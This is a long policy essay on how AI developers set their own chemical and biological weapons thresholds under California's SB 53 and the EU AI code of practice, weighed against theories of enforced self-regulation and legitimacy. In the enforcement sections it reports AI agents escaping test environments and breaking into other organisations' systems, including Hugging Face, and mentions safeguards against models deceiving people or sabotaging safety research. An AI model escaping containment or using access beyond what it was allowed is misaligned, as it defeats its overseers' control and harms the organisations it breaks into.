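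The Commission lists 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to weapons. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't signed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the list either. Companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information, and Article 55 still binds them if their models carry systemic risk. However, they don't have to define weapons tiers if they can satisfy the Commission another way.

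Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, where the Office discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessments and complement tests done before release. Evidence of misuse, for example, could show that a company had set a tier too high. The taskforce would be a natural place to work out a common weapons tier. But because it is a body of signatories, it brings together the regulator and the companies without the public-interest group that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted included.

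### Whether the AI Office can reject a tier

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly and request corrective measures. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company just above California's revenue threshold of $500 million, the EU maximum is at least 15 times California's maximum for one violation.

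None of these powers amounts to advance approval, so if the Office thinks a weapons tier is too lax, it has to act against a company that may already be relying on that tier.

The AI Office could use the code's own wording to challenge a company's risk tiers. The code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The company did not write that standard, so the Office can disagree with the company about whether a tier meets it. If a company set its weapons tier where no foreseeable model would reach it, the Office could conclude that the company wasn't following the code. California's Attorney General has a much weaker argument against a lenient threshold.

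However, a company does not breach the AI Act merely by departing from a voluntary code. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its duties under Article 55, such as assessing and mitigating the risk.

Ordering the company to change its tier would be harder still. In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, the general power to request compliance names Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not Article 55. This is narrower than Christoph's description of the Office as able to require companies to comply with their obligations. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also restrict a model's availability, or have the company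 withdraw or recall it.

The Office can therefore override a lax tier, but it has no clear power to make a developer rewrite one. If its evaluators found that company B's model gave novices dangerous help, the favourable comparison with a rival's chatbot would not protect the company. The Office would have weaker grounds to act if its evaluators only thought the comparison was a poor way to set a threshold, and many disputes would probably be of this kind.

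### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

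Closer attention then fell on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. The companies volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

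These cases concern containment rather than weapons tiers, but they have exposed a legal dispute that affects both. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the testing in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to penalise a company for continuing to develop an unreleased model after finding its weapons risk unacceptable. Measure 4.2 forbids continuing, but the company would be bound only by its promise to follow the code. Papadatos noted a related gap, which is that the code does not cover models used only inside a company. California, by contrast, receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

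European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The Office has few people to carry this out. Days before its powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. If 5 to 15 companies are subject to the duties, that is two to seven officials per company, far fewer than the American aviation regulator had for Boeing alone. The code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

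Even with a larger staff, the Office would depend on companies to learn what had gone wrong. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post. The Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which gives it another source.

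### The European regime against the elements of enforced self-regulation

Europe comes closer than the American states to Braithwaite's model in what the regulator can see and do. The states come closer in compelling every large developer to write a framework and in penalising a developer directly for breaking its own. Asterisks again mark the elements that address the charge of private lawmaking.

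| Element | AI Act and code of practice | Closer to Braithwaite than the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Article 55 compels companies to assess and reduce risks, but only signatories must write frameworks and tiers | No |
| Minimum standards | Four compulsory risks, measurable tiers, a safety margin, and no release if the company finds the risk unacceptable; no common limit on what is acceptable | Yes |
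| Public approval* | None before release; the Office can evaluate a model later and seek safeguards or a recall | Partly |
| Outside participation* | Wide consultation on the code; none required on a company's tiers | Slightly |
| Internal enforcement | Assigned responsibilities for risk; the recommended arrangement includes a senior risk officer who doesn't run research or products | Yes |
| Duty to report when management overrules compliance staff | No, but the model report must describe how the company decided to proceed | Slightly |
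| Public oversight | Unredacted documents, and power to demand information and test models | Yes |
| Punishable breach | Large fines for breaching the act, but none simply for breaking a framework | No, despite the larger fines |

A procedure in Article 93 could take Europe closer still. Before requesting measures, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with a company. If the company offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Company B might offer to measure its model against a search engine instead of a rival's chatbot, and to withhold any model that crossed the resulting threshold. If the Commission accepted, a public body would have judged the line a company drew on weapons assistance and made it binding, which is very close to what Braithwaite meant by public ratification.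 But the procedure is meant for cases where the Office already suspects a serious risk, so a company whose tier attracts no suspicion never has to go through it.

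## The weapons thresholds developers have written, changed and disputed

The American laws and the European code leave each developer to set its own weapons threshold, so the threshold's strictness depends on a few sentences the developer writes. Anthropic and OpenAI both published new documents containing those sentences in 2026. Their thresholds are very similar, and both leave out some of the harm that California's legislature named.

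### The current wording

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for helping people with little training make weapons that already exist, and a higher one for helping to create new weapons. The wording in the table comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May.

| Threshold | Whose ability the model raises | Weapons | How much help | Compared with | What follows |
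|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Helps them "significantly" to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | No stated baseline | Filters, exemptions only for trusted users, continual testing for ways round the filters, security measures |
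| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Chemical and biological weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Replaces a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological and chemical threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create one | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | No release unless safeguards bring the remaining risk down to a level OpenAI accepts |
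| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone through tools and equipment | Highly dangerous new threats; for a model working alone, regulated or new biological ones | Enables the expert to develop the threat, or completes the process itself | No stated baseline | The same |

OpenAI also has an older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which calls these two levels High and Critical. Under it, the company doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

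Google DeepMind's threshold, which Anterola and colleagues quoted in July, defines attackers by their resources instead of their training. A skilled chemist with no money might be one of its "low to medium resourced actors" but would not be a novice under OpenAI's definition.

Even an honest tester would struggle to apply the novice thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If it meant 0.01 per cent, the expected number of successes in a trial with 200 novices would be 0.02, so the trial would almost certainly produce no successes even if the model had reached the threshold.

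The critique still treats misuse as a fairly manageable risk, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does. This reasoning is plausible for most crime but less reassuring for a weapon whose first successful use could kill dozens of people.

The fixed dates in the table are a strength. A company that measures each model against 2021 or 2023 can't fall into the "boiling frog" pattern, in which every model looks harmless compared with the one before it. Company B also couldn't have kept its model below such a threshold by comparing it with a rival's chatbot.

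Both companies can still consider rivals' conduct when deciding how to respond to a model's danger, though not when judging how dangerous it is. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision, and Anthropic must discuss the comparison in its published risk report. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

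The companies also decide for themselves when a model has reached a threshold, and no test result alone determines the answer. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its evaluations. A model that stays below them may be treated as under the threshold, but exceeding them does not necessarily mean a model has reached it. OpenAI decides that by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic's first policy specified its tests in advance, but the company dropped that approach in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

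So far both companies have sometimes used this freedom cautiously, for example by adding weapons safeguards because they could not rule out the danger. Anthropic added its safeguards in May 2025 partly to practise using them.

### Weapons and attackers outside the thresholds

California's definition covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Neither of Anthropic's current weapons thresholds mentions radiological or nuclear weapons, although in May 2025 Anthropic was still applying a threshold for "CBRN weapons" as a whole.

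OpenAI has no tier for nuclear or radiological weapons either. Nuclear weapons require classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, so OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It promises to keep working on threat models with national security officials. This is a respectable reason for a private company not to write a nuclear threshold, but the government holds the classified knowledge and so has good reason to write one. OpenAI's explanation mostly concerns nuclear weapons and leaves the lack of a radiological tier almost unexplained.

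Another gap is help for trained people who want a weapon that already exists. In OpenAI's scheme, a model that gives experts minor uplift or lowers barriers for them stays in Tier 1, the lowest. Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. A model that greatly helps novices will usually help professionals too, so the gap matters mainly for models that would help only professionals. California's phrase "expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, whoever receives it, and could cover such a model.

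The thresholds also differ in the scale of harm they require. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for risks such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and states in a footnote that it has not adopted any statutory definition. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's figure but fall far short of Anthropic's definition. The company addresses the statutory definition in a separate document.

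OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy the California act, but its figure is more than 50 "fatalities", while the act also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 500 would meet the act's threshold but not OpenAI's stated figure. This may just be loose drafting, because OpenAI also says the document covers catastrophic risks as the act defines them, and introduces its figure with the word "including". A company's lawyers could still cite the narrower wording in a dispute.

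### What outside assessors found

The most detailed comparison dates from December 2025, just before California's duties began. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

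Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so the immaturity of the science can't explain most of the gap between the companies' scores and that level.

The result most relevant to weapons thresholds is that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is prepared to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions, numerical or otherwise. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can hardly challenge it because it isn't written down.

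The gap between the typical company and the best available practice was widest in governance. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Braithwaite's proposal relied on a compliance group with the standing to argue with managers, and on this evidence few frontier developers had promised one.

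These scores call for some caution. They involve judgment, and Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from a proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, had led. The researchers assessed what companies had promised, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They also accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a legal duty to follow one's own framework depends on what the company has promised, and Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for a company's own use than for holding it to account. Their criticism of phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" also applies to much of what OpenAI has written since. In its 2026 framework, for example, OpenAI "may solicit" the views of outside experts.

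### One document for the law and another for the company

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of submitting the Responsible Scaling Policy it had maintained since 2023. The new framework covers CBRN threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and has its own capability tiers.

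Anthropic said it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company believed best practice should be, even where that exceeded or differed from the law. The duty of a company to follow its own framework therefore applies to the new document. Anthropic can rewrite the voluntary policy without giving California a justification, although the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply if the policy misdescribed what the company was doing.

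OpenAI made the same division on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the new Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to "specific regulatory obligations". The new document is both OpenAI's framework under California law and the public summary the European code calls for.

OpenAI applies its legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to models above the legal computing thresholds. The company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, doesn't depend on those thresholds, so it would cover a highly capable model built with less computing power even though the legal framework might not.

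Companies have sensible reasons to keep two documents. A company that faced a penalty for missing any goal it announced would announce fewer goals, so it can set more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. Companies also have to satisfy several legislatures whose definitions differ. But a reader who finds a demanding promise on a company's website has to work out which document it belongs to before knowing whether anyone can enforce it.

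### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The company completely rewrote the policy on 24 February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer bound it to meet that standard if its competitors did not.

Anthropic argued, and repeats in the current version, that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

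Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are close for existing weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation but does not guarantee it. They differ much more for new weapons. If a model could help create these, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. It also recommends security roughly at the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own models, Anthropic promises only to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers.

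Some conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic will delay development or deployment as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic falls short of them. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, a term the policy uses only for those that have reached its threshold for automating AI research. No promise to delay would apply to a model that reached either weapons threshold but not that one. Anthropic does state that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to do so, though it would have that freedom without the policy.

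The strength of the argument depends on what attackers would do if one company stopped. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance a year of enabling a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 5.9 per cent. If one stops and nothing else changes, it falls to about 4 per cent. The other two developers' risks would have to rise by about half, to 3 per cent each, to cancel out that reduction. Anthropic would need to show that its absence would increase its rivals' risks by that much.

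For weapons misuse, however, the risks probably aren't independent. Someone refused by Anthropic's model can try another company's, and if that model is equally capable but poorly guarded, Anthropic's restraint protects few people. The company's argument is therefore stronger for weapons than for a risk such as a model escaping its developer's control, which each company's model poses separately.

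But every company can make the same argument, and each one that does gives the others more reason to make it. Two months before the revision, Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. A commitment to stop also matters most when competitors haven't stopped, because a company is then under the most pressure to cut corners, and Anthropic gave up its commitment before it was tested under those conditions.

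In a document meant for self-regulation, Anthropic proposes that third parties oversee all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. It thinks this would be the best way to implement its recommendations. If those third parties were public agencies, this would be something close to the approval that Braithwaite wanted and the state legislatures left out.

No public body had a say in the change. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company keeps old versions online with a log of changes, and it published five versions between February and July. In May it rewrote the threshold for new weapons, explaining in the log only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". An agency with the power of approval would have wanted a fuller explanation,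 but it would also have had to review five versions in under five months.

### Whether a legal duty discourages precise promises

When a law penalises a company for breaking its own rules, a precise rule becomes riskier to write than a vague one, as a case from before the law shows. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late and had departed from the letter of the policy in three other ways. The late round could be identified as a lapse only because the policy set an exact interval. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the interval to six months. It had a decent reason, since the shorter interval had pushed staff towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

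Anthropic's confession in 2024 caused it a little embarrassment. A company that put the same promise in a framework under SB 53, missed it by three days and disclosed it would be admitting to a violation. The legal duty may therefore discourage candour as well as precision, even though regulators should want companies to review their own conduct and publish their failures.

The fine alone can't explain much of the vagueness. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance each year of missing a testing deadline. At the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, or 0.02 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the duty covers. Executives would worry more about a lawsuit in which the state could demand internal records, and about headlines saying the company had broken a safety law.

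Lawyers manage those risks, and they have a large part in the binding document. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which updates it needs. Technical and safety staff may propose changes, and board committees see the material ones. A document produced this way is likely to contain few commitments that the company might fail to keep.

Anthropic's voluntary policy avoids broken promises in another way. When the company describes its safeguards in a risk report, it commits to follow that description or report any departure from it. Its safety roadmap sets goals against which it will publicly grade itself, but these are explicitly not "hard commitments". About once a year, an outside firm reviews the company's compliance with procedure, but not the results. This may well be an honest way to run a safety programme when nobody knows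 what next year's models will need. If a company moved the same terms into a legal framework, though, the state could penalise it for failing to report a change to its safeguards, but not for weakening them.

The law is not to blame for all the vagueness in developers' frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues found plenty of it before any company had a legal duty to comply with its framework. Some pressures also favor precision. The European code requires measurable tiers, and OpenAI's 2026 framework gives examples of what a model in each weapons tier can do. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition grew. That seems right, within limits. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment on safeguards and explained the change publicly. SB 53 did not prevent this, nor did it have to, because the commitment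 was in the other document.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and for the first time a state could have penalised the company if the accusation was true. The case concerned cyberattacks rather than weapons, but it is relevant here because it raises the question of who decides what a company's rule means.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first to reach the High level for cyber risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had pointed out that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk. These were meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging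 safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked that ability. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had set out its reading in the safety report it published with the model.

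Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule the ability out, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided.

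OpenAI had written the rule, explained what it meant on the day it applied, chosen the tests and judged the results. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong, and its reading has some logic, because a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But if an agency had approved the framework, it would have had a record of what both sides understood the rule to mean, and it might have asked about autonomy before there was a product to release.

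The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If such a case reached court, judges could apply either of two principles to an ambiguous framework, because the company drafts it and the state punishes breaches. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state. They also tend to read ambiguous penalties in favour of the defendant, which would favour the company. If courts took the second approach, companies would have a strong incentive to leave their rules unclear.

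OpenAI published its separate legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, about three and a half months after the dispute. It has no equivalent of the requirement the two sides had argued over. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. Nothing shows that the dispute led to this, and OpenAI said it wrote the document because of the California and European rules. A watchdog that brought the same complaint today would find it harder to tie to the text that California can enforce. It might still argue that the legal framework incorporates the Preparedness Framework, because it refers readers there for details of how the company approves releases.

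OpenAI is also changing its Preparedness Framework. It announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the policy, which no longer suited the systems it was building, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By then OpenAI suspected that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber risk, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 1 September OpenAI assessed Astra under the existing policy and placed it at the Critical level, though rewriting a threshold just as a model approaches it invites suspicion. The Financial Times had meanwhile reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments, which OpenAI denies (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

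Outsiders would find it harder to start a similar dispute about a weapons threshold. The Midas Project could cite public rankings of how well models work unaided, which anyone could check. But companies have good reason to withhold the details of weapons tests, because those details might help an attacker. A watchdog that suspected a model of giving novices "meaningful" help would have little evidence of its own, while the company would have seen all the results. It would also have to argue over what "meaningful" means, since the word is undefined.

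## What it would mean for a privately drawn line to have public legitimacy

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rule, but the two sides did not argue about whether OpenAI should have been the one to write it. The question of legitimacy is whether a company has any right to decide how much help with a weapon is too much. People call a rule legitimate when the public accepts it, when the public has good reason to accept it, or simply when the rule is good. A weapons threshold could meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

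### Acceptance, right and correctness

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes sociological from normative legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. People who argue about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually arguing about whether it has this right, not whether most people believe it does.

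An advertising campaign could win a developer more public acceptance, but it wouldn't give the developer any more right to set the threshold. Having the power to enforce a threshold doesn't give it that right either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz for the view that legitimate authority actually holds the right to rule, unlike de facto authority, which is merely effective. Developers have de facto authority over refusal lines, since a user whose question is blocked by a filter gets no answer from that model.

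Legitimacy is also different from correctness. Suppose a resident puts up a home-made sign limiting traffic outside a school to 20 miles an hour. That may be the right limit, but the reason to slow down is the children's safety, not the sign. If the town council sets a needlessly slow limit of 10, drivers should still keep to it while they campaign for a change. Buchanan and Keohane would say these drivers have a "content-independent" reason to comply, one that doesn't depend on thinking the rule is good.

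They give two arguments against the view that an institution must be just to be legitimate. People disagree too much about justice to use it as the standard, and even people who agreed about it would need working institutions to make progress towards it. Weapons thresholds provoke similar disagreement. A vaccine researcher may think a threshold too strict while a security official thinks it too loose. If the right body had set the threshold by a fair procedure, both could accept it for the time being without changing their minds.

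When a developer sets a weapons threshold, it decides how much danger to create for people who have never used its model and had no chance to refuse. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the developer has a right to rule, even though a company needs nobody's permission to limit its own product, just as a bookshop can decline to stock a book. A lenient threshold needs more justification than a strict one because it puts those people in more danger. But a strict threshold can need some too, because if the few companies with capable models all block the nurse's question about chemical casualties, she has no comparable model to turn to.

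### A say, good results and a fair procedure

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf took two sources of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998), input legitimacy means that binding decisions come from the preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy means that decisions serve the common interest by dealing with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation can't solve.

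A weapons threshold would have input legitimacy only if the public or its representatives decided how much risk of an attack to accept in return for useful help with medicine and chemistry. They could decide this without reading the test questions. A threshold with output legitimacy would prevent attacks without blocking much legitimate work. Scharpf also counts courts, checks and balances, and elections towards output legitimacy, because they keep office-holders from serving themselves and their clients. A developer has a commercial interest in a lenient threshold, so it would need comparable restraints.

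Developers would find it natural to rely on output legitimacy, since they know their models best. But attacks are so rare that neither a developer nor its critics can yet prove whether its threshold produces good results. In another essay looking back on the distinction between input and output legitimacy, Scharpf gave priority to output, but acknowledged that some colleagues thought even ranking the two equally falsified the democratic principle.

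Democracies leave many decisions to unelected experts. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU*, report Scharpf's observation that all advanced democracies justifiably delegate a great deal, including central banking and criminal prosecution. A developer might compare setting a weapons threshold to a central bank setting interest rates. The comparison supports leaving the threshold to experts, but not to experts who sell the model, because a legislature gives the central bank its task and can change it, and the bank's officials don't earn more by setting the wrong rate.

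Scharpf was also concerned about decisions that affect people who have no vote on them. Germans might have authorised their central bank's interest rates, but those rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had authorised them. Frontier models raise this problem in a severe form because California's legislators answer to Californians, while someone who built a weapon with a model's help could attack people anywhere. Even a threshold that the legislature wrote itself would lack input legitimacy for most of the people at risk.

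Throughput legitimacy concerns what happens between the public's demands and the final decision. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether decision-makers are accountable and whether their procedures are transparent, inclusive and open. Scholars often assume that good results can offset a lack of participation, and that participation can offset poor results. Schmidt and Wood hold that fair procedure can't make up for the lack of either, though a bad procedure can cast doubt on both.

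By this standard, a developer would have to explain how it chose its threshold, hear from people outside the company and answer to someone who could hold it responsible. Schmidt and Wood warn that these qualities can conflict, for example when a process includes too many participants of one kind, such as businesses. With weapons, openness can also conflict with safety. A developer could reduce this conflict by consulting widely on acceptable risk while showing its test details only to reviewers with security clearance.

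### Rule-makers that are not elected

Developers are not governments, so standards designed for elected rulers may not suit them. *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, by the British legal scholar Julia Black, studies international regulators that have no legal mandate, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Black mainly asks when people do accept a regulator, not when they should. Some accept it because it serves their interests, some because they think it morally right, and some because they regard it as inevitable. Acceptance based on interest is the most fragile, and acceptance based on inevitability is the most durable. Some people may accept developers' thresholds as inevitable because they have never considered who else could set them.

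Black distinguishes four kinds of argument about when people should accept a regulator. Constitutional claims concern law and fair procedure, justice claims concern the regulator's aims, functional claims concern its expertise and results, and democratic claims concern who takes part. A developer that stresses its knowledge of its own model makes a functional claim. Critics who call its threshold private lawmaking make constitutional and democratic claims, which the developer can't answer with more evidence of its expertise.

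A body can also be legitimate in one role but not in another. Black cites Michael Froomkin's argument that ICANN, which manages internet domain names, may legitimately handle technical coordination but not broader policy, because it makes decisions in private and with limited participation. Likewise, a developer might be the right body to measure what its model can do without being the right body to decide how much danger other people should bear.

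Buchanan and Keohane propose a normative standard of legitimacy for institutions that can't be fully democratic. They wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which states create by consent, so applying it to a company extends it beyond its original purpose. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people can't get otherwise, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more. It must also follow the procedures and pursue the goals it professes. The more fully an institution meets these conditions, the stronger its claim.

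The condition about alternatives matters most for weapons thresholds. In 2023 a developer could fairly say that nobody else would write a threshold if it didn't. That argument weakens as soon as a public body could write a better one, even if the developer's conduct hasn't changed. The condition about professed goals would count against a developer that repeatedly ignored its framework, however good the framework was.

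Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane also want it to justify its controversial decisions in public and release the information its critics need. Critics must be able to challenge both the standards used to judge the institution and the choice of judges. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. They would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld information outsiders needed to assess it. Some secrecy about weapons tests is justified, so the presumption should apply only to a developer that won't show its evidence even to reviewers with security clearance.

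Raz's theory gives more weight to expertise. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons she already has by following instructions than by deciding for herself. A hill walker who wants to get down safely is better off following a guide who knows the mountain. Everyone already has a strong reason not to help a mass murderer. If a developer understood the danger better than anyone else, its staff and customers might act on that reason more reliably by following its threshold than by judging each request themselves.

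But a developer may not be the best guide. It would have to show that people would do better following its threshold than one set by a government agency with classified knowledge of weapons. Knowing best also doesn't seem enough to create a right to rule, since an accountant can't take over her neighbour's finances just because she would manage them better. Raz later added the condition that authority is justified only where getting a matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. That condition is plausibly met for judging which help would be useful to an attacker, but much less plausibly for deciding how much useful knowledge a society should give up for safety, which citizens have good reason to want to decide themselves.

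### What a state can do with a private rule

A state can adopt a private rule after reviewing it, delegate the power to make the rule within limits, or require a firm to keep its own commitments.

Accounting provides a clear case of adoption. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes standards for company accounts, and the European Union has incorporated them into its law. Each standard becomes a public rule when the European Commission adopts it. The Commission can reject a standard, and in 2004 it adopted the one on financial instruments without some provisions it objected to. Black reports that the EU and the United States wanted a monitoring body in return for their support, to strengthen oversight in the public interest.

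Congress delegated such a power in 1893, when it wanted railway companies to use freight cars with couplings at a uniform height. It let the American Railway Association, which represented the companies, choose the height. The Interstate Commerce Commission had to publish the association's figure and would choose one itself only if the association failed to. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1908. Congress had already decided what to regulate and why, and left the industry to decide little more than the height.

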